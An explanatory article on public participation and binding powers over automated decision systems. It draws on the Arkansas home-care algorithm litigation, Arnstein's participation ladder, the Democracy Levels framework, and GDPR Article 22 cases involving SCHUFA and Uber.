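# Whether public feedback on an AI system should include the power to halt it or change its decisions

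## Who an AI system affects and how they can respond

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems often ask the public for its views through hearings, surveys, complaint forms and advisory councils. This feedback is usually advisory, meaning the organisation may consider it and then reject it. Researchers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether people should also hold binding powers, which would let them make decisions the organisation must follow. Such a power might let a person have an automated decision replaced (reversal), let a group stop a whole system temporarily while someone examines or corrects it (suspension), or let people prevent a system from going ahead at all (veto).

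Two parties recur in these disputes. The operator is the public body or company that runs an AI system and makes decisions about it unless someone else has the power to. The affected public is the people whose lives change because of the system's decisions or operation, whether or not they use it. In the US state of Arkansas, the operator and the affected public fought for three years over a home-care programme, and court records and local reporting document nearly every step.

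### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Medicaid is the public health insurance for people on low incomes that US states run with federal money. In Arkansas it pays carers to help about 8,000 disabled and elderly people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet at home. For about 17 years, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services assessed each recipient and decided their hours of help. In January 2016 the department, the operator in this case, replaced the nurses' judgement with a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a nurse still completed a 286-question assessment, but software then placed the recipient in one of 23 tiers. The department had set the weekly hours for each tier, from six to 81. A nurse who thought the result was wrong could not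 move the recipient to another tier.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that an assessor came in 2016, typed in her answers and told her she would now get 32, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs wrote a poem to the state asking it "to return to the human based assessment". *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, opens with a recipient who also asked for the system to be turned off, and reports that no one in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas fact sheet for recipients, reports that the director of the responsible division and high-ranking staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm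 and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

By May 2016 the change had cut hours for 47% of recipients and raised them for 43%, but the department did not publish the size of the cuts or increases. The seven people who later sued in state court had lost an average of 43% of their hours. The department defended RUGs as more objective than the nurses, whose discretion it said was open to favouritism. Recipients replied that the department had produced no evidence of such bias.

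Before RUGs went out of use in January 2019, recipients responded in four ways, and a different person or body decided the outcome of each.

### Complaint, appeal, lawsuit and a change in the rules

Complaining takes the least effort, but the operator decides how much weight to give a complaint. Hundreds of recipients complained. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who took up their cause, recalled that the nurses would answer, "It's not me; it's the computer". The nurses who heard the complaints could not change the hours, and the people who could did not know how the software had calculated them. The complaints mattered mainly because some reached Legal Aid, which gained clients and evidence from them.

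An appeal is a request to reconsider one automated decision, and in Arkansas a hearing officer ruled on it. Recipients had 30 days to file. Those who filed within ten days kept their old hours of care until the hearing, but owed the department the cost of that care if they lost. They could read the file, call witnesses and submit doctors' statements. If they won, they kept their earlier hours, so on paper an appeal could lead to a binding reversal. But Lecher reported that of 196 people who had appealed at one point, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients arguing on procedural grounds.

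The hearings probably missed real errors, although the low success rate does not prove that the other 187 deserved to win. The software vendor had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong calculations for hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them. It had also installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Nobody arguing over their own assessment could have spotted either problem. When officials learned of the coding error, some suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) point out in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that the algorithm stays the same even when an individual wins, so the next person has to appeal against the same fault.

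A lawsuit moves the decision to a judge, who applies existing law. Legal Aid first sued in federal court on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia whose care the department had cut from 46 to 35 hours a week. During the trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the algorithm, reviewed her assessment and found that the software had put her in the wrong tier. The judge ordered the department to restore her hours until it explained the cut in writing. The order covered only her case, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) notes, although the department promised to fix its notices for everyone. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported. The department rewrote its notices but kept using RUGs.

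The second suit, in state court, challenged how the department had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas law requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule, describe it and take comments. The department's notice had not mentioned RUGs, and a letter had assured recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". Judge Wendell Griffen's first order protected only the seven plaintiffs. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017 and agreed that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's appeals first, because those appeals would be futile and the harm was already serious. People had gone without food and sat in soiled clothes. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' account of the case, Griffen barred it on 14 May 2018 from using RUGs for any recipient in the state until it had properly adopted the rule.

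That order suspended the whole system, but only because the department had not given proper notice. Griffen had not ruled that the hours were too few or the algorithm unsound, so the department could fix the problem by redoing the paperwork. Three days later it took an emergency rule containing the same method to a panel of legislators, who approved it. Griffen called this "a manufactured emergency" and held the department in contempt of court, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The majority reasoned that Griffen had demanded only a "properly promulgated" rule and that the emergency procedure met that description. The chief justice, dissenting, thought the department had deliberately reissued the method the judge had forbidden.

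The fourth kind of response is a change in law or policy, which legislators and agency officials decide. After Griffen blocked the emergency rule as well, the department had to go through the full procedure, and it held five public hearings in July 2018. Disabled recipients told legislators that their hours had become inadequate, and the public health committees of both chambers recommended rejecting the rule, but a rules subcommittee approved it in September. One of the subcommittee's chairmen, Kim Hammer, told the recipients in the room that RUGs "is not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

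The halt also harmed people. The department maintained that it had no other authorised way to assess anyone, and by the end of August 1,869 new enrollees were waiting with no care hours, while 2,411 existing recipients were overdue for reassessment. Luke Mattingly, who ran a regional agency for older people, agreed that the cuts had been wrong but said that 30 hours would help someone with none a lot. De Liban answered that nurses could have resumed setting the hours. The department said federal officials would not allow this, but one of its deputy directors testified that he knew of no request to use another method. If the department could have gone back to the nurses, it caused much of the backlog itself, and the backlog is weak evidence of the harm done by suspension itself.

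Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October, less than five months after imposing it. In December lawmakers approved a different method of awarding hours, and the department switched to it in January, according to a later report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Johnson and colleagues attribute the end of RUGs to the court's ruling and the work of recipients, lawyers and journalists. The dates better support the second part of that explanation, because RUGs came back lawfully after the ruling and ended when officials and legislators chose to replace it, after two lawsuits and a summer of testimony.

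Nobody granted the original request for human assessment. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought the case, the replacement was simpler but still algorithmic, and it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. A separate lawsuit over those terminations ended in a $460,000 settlement. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) reported that the department also agreed to change its notices and continue benefits automatically for people who appeal.

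### The systems in question and the operator's default power

RUGs was a flowchart of rules that fit on about twenty printed pages, very different from what most people now picture when they think of AI. Writers on public participation generally still count such systems as AI. Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, uses the term for a broad range of automated decision-making, and the technique used makes little difference to a person who has lost 24 hours of care a week.

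Scoring and eligibility systems like RUGs sort people for benefits, loans, jobs or medical care. Health insurers increasingly rely on AI to decide which treatments to cover (*When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). Police use surveillance software that matches faces in photographs or camera footage against a database. Content moderation software removes posts and closes accounts on online platforms. Employers use tools to track, rate or schedule staff. Amazon, for instance, put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and some drivers covered them with stickers. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are often built into products that other companies sell.

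The four responses suit some of these systems better than others. Someone who loses a benefit normally receives a notice and can appeal. But a passer-by whose face the police have scanned may never find out, and a general-purpose model can do harm even when no one has made a decision about a particular person.

In all of them, the operator holds the power unless a law, contract or court order gives it to someone else. It builds or buys the system, pays the staff who act on the results and can switch it off. Other organisations may be involved without sharing that power. In Arkansas, a research coalition called InterRAI had designed the algorithm, a company called the Center for Information Management had installed it, and federal officials had approved the wider programme. But the department chose to use RUGs and set the hours for each tier. Fries says he recommends phasing such systems in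 gradually and leaving people some room to adjust the results, and that Arkansas officials ignored this advice, which they were free to do.

An operator is in a stronger position when it controls information about its system. Idaho, which built a similar tool, refused to disclose the formula to people whose care budgets it had cut, saying the formula was a trade secret. Osman and colleagues describe requests to all 50 states for records on home-care algorithms. Fewer than half of the states produced documents, and the algorithms themselves were available for only five states.

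One argument for leaving the power with the operator is that it has to stay within a budget and answer for everyone it serves, including the 43% who gained hours under RUGs and the people stuck on the waiting list. Fries similarly argued that the algorithm let officials do what they could with the resources they had. But the size of those resources is itself a political choice, and people have trouble contesting that choice when they cannot see how the system works.

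### Affected people, users, customers and citizens

Proposals to give "the public" a say often fail to distinguish a system's users, its vendor's customers and the wider public it affects. One example is electronic visit verification, an app that US home-care workers paid through Medicaid must use to record their location, tasks and hours. Gilman describes Nancy Morrell, who uses the app while looking after her disabled sister seven days a week. The sister need never touch it, but it interrupts her care as often as four times a day, and in many states it draws an electronic boundary around the client's home that makes both client and carer feel under house arrest. Both women belong to the affected public (Morrell's pay also came late when the system failed), while the vendor's customer is a state agency that buys the software. The vendor would hear from neither sister if it consulted only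 its customers, and only from Morrell if it surveyed only users. Federal law requires states to seek "stakeholder input" on these apps but does not define the phrase, and Gilman reports that states have left out labour and disability advocates.

Citizens vote for the legislators who can change the rules, but most of them may never encounter the system. The Arkansas programme served roughly 8,000 people in a state of about three million, so almost everyone in a statewide vote on RUGs would have been someone who did not stand to lose a carer. Recipients also could not switch to another programme, as a customer might, because the state ran the only one of its kind open to them.

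### Which powers, held by whom, over what

Any proposal to let the public halt an AI system or change its decisions has to specify what the power is, who holds it, and what it applies to. The power can be reversal, suspension, veto, or a weaker form of influence that is closer to advice. The holder might be the individual concerned, a board that affected people elect, a workforce, a city council, the voters at large, or a court acting at someone's request. The power can apply to a single decision, a whole system, a planned change to it, or the budget and rules behind it. It also matters whether the operator or a higher body can override the result.

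In Arkansas, each recipient could ask a hearing officer to reverse a single decision, but hearing officers almost never did. A judge could suspend the system, but only for a breach of existing law, and legislators could authorise it again. Recipients had a right to notice and a right to comment, but once the department had given notice and taken comments, it could bring RUGs back regardless of what recipients had said. Recipients had no power, individually or together, to stop the system on the grounds of what it was doing to them.

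## Degrees of public power, from advice to binding decisions

Planners argued about the value of a right to comment, like the one Arkansas recipients had, long before such disputes involved software. Writers on AI still borrow vocabulary from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme that paid cities to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. She complained that officials used phrases like "citizen involvement" to obscure who held power. She defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and ranked eight forms of it by how far people could determine the result.

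To compare the forms, suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and uses software to give each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. When a score passes 80, the software stops the payment until an investigator reviews the claim. People whose wages change from week to week, such as cleaners and agency carers, often score above 80 without having done anything wrong. The city's benefits office is the operator, and the claimants are the affected public.

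### Arnstein's ladder

| Rung | Group | What it could mean for the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | The city puts claimants on a powerless committee and uses their names to promote the score |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Claimants who object get a course on budgeting |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The city sends out a leaflet explaining that it scores claims |
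| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The city holds a hearing or runs a survey, then decides |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two hand-picked claimants join a board on which officials can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The city and a claimants' organisation negotiate the rules, and neither can change the terms alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that sets the cut-off |
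| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Claimants run the anti-fraud programme, and outsiders must negotiate with them to change it |

Arnstein accepted that asking for opinions could be a legitimate step, but she called consultation a "sham" when it was all people got, because they had no assurance that officials would take their views into account. Officials could count the people who came to a meeting or filled in a questionnaire and present the total as proof of involvement. In New Haven, Connecticut, staff asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and described this as participation in planning, although the residents had no part in drawing up the proposal.

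Consultation could also produce misleading answers. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children, but most of them did not know what else they could ask for. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Claimants in the invented city would be in the same position if the office asked them how to word the letter about a stopped payment but never mentioned that staff could phone them first.

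Advice sometimes changes a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that people who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to create new credit institutions instead. Arnstein's objection still applies, because the residents would have had no recourse if the planners had stuck to their first idea.

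Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer one explanation of why advice so often has no effect. They studied 22 documents about three public-sector systems in the United States. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can count and audit, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and that a demand not to use the system at all fits none of these forms, a problem they call the "legibility trap". In the invented city, the office might record a claimant's demand to scrap the score in a spreadsheet under "other concerns". Pandey and Saxena add that a legal duty to consult does not remove the problem, because agencies would document their compliance in the same way. Three cases selected for their differences cannot show how common this is, and official documents are poor evidence of what officials would have done with a fuller record.

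Arnstein knew the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc. In the invented city, for example, some claimants might want a stricter score if they thought fraud was using up the budget. The ladder also mainly describes people's standing in an organisation, such as how many seats they hold, and does not specify what happens to a decision after they make it.

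### The six Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) classifies decisions by how much of each one an organisation has handed over to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly chosen by lottery. The paper counts a process as democratic if it treats participants as equals at some essential stage. Its Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5 and were inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions.

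At L0 the benefits office alone sets the cut-off of 80 and decides that a high score stops the payment. Claimants can complain, or appeal a single decision where the law allows it, but nobody has to ask what they think of the score.

The office moves to L1 when it lets a democratic process inform its decision. It might invite 40 claimants, picked by lottery, to spend two weekends discussing the score. Suppose they recommend that staff phone people before stopping their payments. The office can accept this, ignore it, or make a different change, such as raising the cut-off to 85, and present that as its response to the panel. It also decides when the panel meets and what to ask it, so it could have limited the discussion to the wording of letters.

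At L2 the claimants themselves write the rule that no payment stops until an investigator has spoken to the claimant. The rule must be complete enough for staff to apply as it stands, and it takes effect unless the office amends or overrides it. The office can do so only through a procedure, or on grounds, that it set out beforehand. For instance, it might have 30 days to publish a finding that the rule is unlawful or would exceed the budget. The main difference from L1 is that the rule comes into force if the office does nothing, whereas an L1 proposal lapses.

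The office gives up its override at L3. It must apply the rule unless an agreed procedure finds that doing so is technically or legally impossible, or that the panel has exceeded its remit. It can still avoid an unwelcome result because it decides whether to convene a panel. The panel's binding power may also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a process whose decisions are binding for two years, or until an AI model passes a particular test.

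At L4 the office commits in advance to holding a binding process whenever a specified condition is met. A panel might have to meet before the vendor installs a new version of the software, or whenever investigators clear more than 30% of the households whose payments stopped in a quarter. Claimants no longer have to wait for the office to decide to consult them. But they depend on the office to count its errors honestly, and a 30% trigger does not help them if the true figure is 29%.

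L5 gives democratic bodies control of the decision-making process. Claimants' representatives could lower the 30% trigger, add another, or change how the city picks panel members, while a separate body checked what they did. Ovadya and colleagues call this metagovernance, meaning decisions about how to make decisions. This control covers only the area the organisation has handed over, so the office could give the representatives complete control over its opening hours and none over the fraud score.

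The framework illustrates each level with a hypothetical example, but it also classifies real cases, which show that one institution can sit at both ends of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4 and its policy advice at L1. They also tentatively place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in gathering public views on a chatbot's principles, at L1. The levels measure only how much power an institution has handed over. An office could reach L3 with a panel that was badly informed or unlike most claimants, and would then have to carry out the panel's decision even if it was a bad one.

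### What the word "binding" leaves open

If the city announced that claimants had binding power over the fraud score, they would need to ask what the power covered, when they could use it, who could invoke it and who could override the result.

A binding power can cover very little. A tribunal that orders the office to restart one household's payment has binding power, but its order doesn't change the scoring system. A panel that sets the cut-off controls a rule and may help thousands of people, but it cannot decide whether the city should score claims at all. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that participants would have real control only if they could refuse a system's development, which they often cannot. Both writers also want laws that give participation "teeth", since developers otherwise decide who takes part and on what terms. A narrow power can still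 be the more useful one, because a household that cannot pay this week's rent needs its payment restored more than it needs a vote on next year's cut-off.

Claimants have more evidence about the score if they decide on it later, but by then it is harder to reject. Before the city adopts the score, claimants can refuse it easily because nobody depends on it yet, but they have only the vendor's word for how well it works. After a year they know which households it gets wrong, but the city may have signed a long contract and laid off investigators. Gilman recommends involving the public starting with the decision whether to adopt a tool, because officials become attached to a choice once they have made it.

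Approval before launch also covers only the version that people saw. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, observes that control usually returns to the builders or the commissioning body after launch, even though AI systems keep changing through new data, updates and wider use. Its author is working on a crisis-reporting system in Malawi in which community councils would oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. The author describes the work as an early experiment, and its meetings, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

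Much also depends on who can invoke the power. If only the office can call a panel, claimants must wait for it to do so. Allowing them to call one with a petition of 500 signatures would remove that dependence, but claimants who do not know one another and may fear an investigation would struggle to collect the signatures. If one claimant could halt the score, a single mistaken or malicious complaint might affect all 20,000 households. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues for pause triggers and audit rights as basic parts of AI governance, citing planning research on how powerful interests capture participation that lacks enforceable authority. The invented city would need both, because without a right to audit the office's figures, claimants could not tell whether the error rate had reached the trigger.

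The panel's power also depends on how easily it can be overridden. A council that can set aside the panel's decision at its next meeting, by a simple majority and without explanation, leaves the panel much weaker than one that needs two-thirds of its members and must publish its reasons. Emergency exceptions also weaken the panel if the operator decides what counts as an emergency. The ordinance that governs police surveillance technology in Oakland, California, has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Pandey and Saxena report that the ordinance's own organisers immediately saw it as a way for officials to evade the rules. If the benefits office could ignore the panel in "urgent" cases and define urgency itself, the panel's nominally L3 power would become advisory whenever the office chose.

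### A delay that constrains more than a vote

A power that seems weak can restrict an operator more than a formal vote does. Suppose claimants in the invented city hold six of the ten seats on a board that votes once a year on whether to keep the fraud score, but the council can reverse the result at its next meeting without giving reasons. Claimants in a neighbouring city with the same software have no seats on any board, but the office there is not allowed to stop a payment until an investigator has written down specific reasons for suspecting that household and given it 14 days to reply.

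If the score flags 400 households a week and a proper statement of reasons takes two hours, the second city needs 800 investigator hours a week. Ten investigators working 35 hours each have 350 hours, enough for 175 statements. The office must hire more people, raise the cut-off or drop over half of the cases. This duty limits what the office can do every week, whereas the first city's vote may have no effect a month later.

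The office could easily meet that duty in name only. If staff could paste the same paragraph into every letter, the two hours would shrink to a few minutes and the office could go back to stopping 400 payments. The duty constrains the office only if a judge or tribunal rejects empty reasons. Delay also helps people less when they are waiting for help, like the new enrollees in Arkansas.

Arnstein's account of Philadelphia shows how the power to delay decisions can strengthen a group with a minority of votes. City officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it. A community spokesman threatened a protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. They used the time to replace the section on citizen participation, and the city sent their version to Washington word for word. Their version gave the residents' organisation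 only five of the 11 seats on the policy committee. But the city's planning agency could not submit any plan to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The organisation also received over $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers.

New Haven residents had more formal power, with 11 of 21 seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, and Arnstein placed them one rung above Philadelphia's. New Haven's majority could approve a plan of its own, which Philadelphia's five members could not. But Philadelphia's five seats and right to delay plans were about as effective as a majority for stopping a plan residents disliked. Neither arrangement clearly reaches L2, because federal law required the city council in both places to approve a plan before it took effect. Arnstein wrote while both cities were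 still planning, so her article does not show which residents got more of what they wanted.

Environmental law offers evidence from a much longer period. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies must study the effects of a major project and involve the public before they approve it, but the public gets no vote. Gilman cites research finding that the process can still lead agencies to abandon projects likely to meet public disapproval. She also cites a 2008 National Academies review that associated public participation with better decisions on average. She adds that these results depend on the quality of the process. The association could also exist because agencies willing to run a good process make better decisions in general.

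Gilman defines public participation as measures that give the people most likely to be affected by a system influence over its design and deployment, "including decision-making power". Her environmental evidence supports that power less directly than it supports an enforceable duty to study a project and listen to people before acting, which is the kind of "hard law" requirement she recommends for AI. An operator can satisfy such a duty and still proceed, as the Arkansas department did with RUGs and as the invented office could once it had hired enough investigators.

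### How often AI projects have shared decisions

By the early 2020s, many researchers were describing their work as participatory AI. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much power such projects gave participants. They searched a large computing library and the proceedings of leading AI conferences, and selected 80 papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why people took part, who they were, what they could influence and how. The team also interviewed 12 people who had written some of these papers.

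All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how a system explained its output. Only eight let them give input on the model itself, such as the cut-off for a decision (a score of 80 in the invented city). Eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI as the solution. Project leads chose most of the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout. Of the 68 that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 engaged people just once.

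Interviewees often wanted to do more and blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

Delgado and colleagues found no projects that let people reject AI, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they selected papers about designing AI systems. A project that participants stopped at the outset would probably never have entered the sample. The other figures do not have this problem, and they show that even researchers who chose the label "participatory" seldom opened the main decisions to the people they invited. They are weaker evidence about government agencies and companies that never publish research. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts ordinary AI practice at informing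 or consultation at best, though it relies on other researchers' findings and has no count of its own.

Newer collections are larger, but their compilers had other purposes. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton gathered 95 projects from around the world by searching Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish for material from 2017 to 2024. They wanted variety and stopped when their searches no longer turned up new kinds of project. The most common methods were workshops (or working groups) and interviews. A workshop can end in a vote or just a list of ideas, so the method alone does not show who decided.

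Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, combined those 95 projects with others to reach 131. The collection includes 39 community-led projects, 26 that used co-design and 22 with participatory governance, but only six public consultations. Much of the apparent shift of power compared with the 2023 review comes from the selection rules, which excluded projects that tested a system on users without giving them influence over decisions. Mushkani warns that the figures describe the collection and not the field. The term "community-led" also identifies who runs a project, which does not establish that a separate operator has to obey anyone. Only three projects fell under co-governance. Participation was most common in defining the problem (85 projects) and less common in deployment (33) and model training (16).

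## The right to have an automated decision reviewed and reversed

Most participatory AI projects ask groups of people how a system should work. Lawmakers have paid more attention to a narrower power that one person holds over one decision, like the Arkansas recipients' right to a hearing over their hours of care. France's data protection law of January 1978 included an early version, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea from that law to a 1995 EU directive and then to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Brazil, the United Kingdom and some US states have written their own versions. Lawmakers have also cut back several of these rights, and in Brazil and Colorado they did so before anyone could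 use them.

### Six rights after a loan refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. The bank's software scores her at 540, below the cut-off of 600, and refuses her within seconds. Her credit file contains an unpaid debt of €2,000 that belongs to someone with a similar name. The law might give her any of six rights, which people often lump together under a phrase like "the right to appeal".

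| Right | What she gets | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message telling her that software made the decision | She does not know why it refused her |
| Explanation | The main reasons, for example that the unpaid debt cost her 80 points | The refusal stands, even if a reason is wrong |
| Correction of data | The debt comes off her file | The bank may leave its earlier decision in place |
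| Human review | A bank employee looks at her application afresh | The employee may refuse her again |
| Reversal | A new decision grants her the loan | The bank keeps using the same software on everyone else |
| Compensation | Money for her losses, such as €900 in extra interest on a dearer loan elsewhere | She still does not have the original loan |

She would probably need several of these rights. Without notice, she may not know there is anything to challenge, and without an explanation, she may never find the stranger's debt. The right to correction helps her only because the data are wrong. If the software instead took points off everyone who had moved house twice in a year, her file could be accurate. She would then have nothing to correct, though she might have a good argument against the rule. An employee could act on that argument only if the bank let its staff override the score.

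An order to decide again may also leave the applicant with the same outcome. A court might find that the bank handled her application unlawfully and tell it to start over, and the bank could then refuse her again for better reasons. She is in a weaker position here than someone who has lost a public benefit. Legislation usually sets out who is entitled to a benefit, so a tribunal can order an agency to pay it, but a bank has no general duty to lend.

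### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing expressly includes profiling, the use of someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as whether they will repay a debt.

The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a bank employee weighs the score along with other evidence and then decides, Article 22 does not apply. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, issued guidelines saying that the human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. Article 22 therefore still applies if the employee approves whatever the software recommends. But an applicant would struggle to prove this, because only the bank knows how often its staff disagree with the score.

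A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when an agency denies a benefits claim or a company ends a customer's contract. The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but its introductory notes give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The refusal the woman received would therefore qualify.

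Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it only allowed objections, a bank could automate every refusal and respond only to those who complained, and people who did not know that software had refused them would get no protection. The Working Party read it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and the EU's highest court later took the same view.

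The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The bank in the example would probably rely on the contract exception, but the Working Party's guidelines require an operator to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. A bank with enough staff to check refusals would find it harder to argue that full automation is necessary. Relying on consent is also difficult, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without consenting has little freedom to refuse. Even under these exceptions, software may use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

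When an operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The operator provides the human intervention, so the woman's reviewer would be a bank employee. Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must consider or when a challenge should succeed, so the bank could read her objections carefully, refuse her again and still comply. If she thought the bank had broken the law, she could complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and another article of the GDPR would entitle her to compensation for any damage the breach caused.

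Article 22 guarantees less when a government agency acts under a law that authorises automated decisions. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. Someone whose benefit has stopped because of a fraud score may therefore depend on the safeguards the national legislature chose to include.

### What the EU court added

Credit scoring posed a problem for Article 22 because one company often calculates the score and another uses it. In the case that tested this, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

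The lender that made the decision could not explain the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA, which could explain it, denied having decided anything. If the Court of Justice of the EU had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had nobody to question. The court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

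A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 and must offer the safeguards that come with it. But the court set no numerical test for "draws strongly", so a lender that gives real weight to income, savings and an interview as well as the score may keep the agency outside Article 22.

The court ruled on explanations in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling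 her how far different data would have changed the result might be. In the invented loan case, the bank could tell the woman that she would have scored 620 without the €2,000 debt, which would show her what to challenge and why it mattered.

The judgment also limits the use of trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The agency cannot simply refuse, as Idaho did when people asked for the formula behind their care budgets. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

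Both judgments make it easier to find out about a decision and to demand a human review, but neither required a company to grant the loan or the phone contract.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have tested in court how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Several drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. In other claims, against Uber and its competitor Ola, drivers sought their data and information about how the apps managed them. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the cases.

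Uber argued that employees had examined the fraud cases before closing the accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that in all but one of the cases the employees' involvement had been little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that they did enough to influence the result. The court also treated several more routine processes as automated decisions, including how Uber assigned rides and set fares and how Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Drivers may never notice any single decision of this kind, but together these decisions largely determine their earnings.

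The court mainly ordered the companies to disclose information. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything the drivers had asked for. Enforcing the orders took more litigation, and in October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion about a different group of drivers in August 2026, when it fined Uber for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people about how an operator uses their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), 171 French drivers had complained, and the authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems could automatically suspend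 drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports that the fine was the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines against it also remain unresolved.

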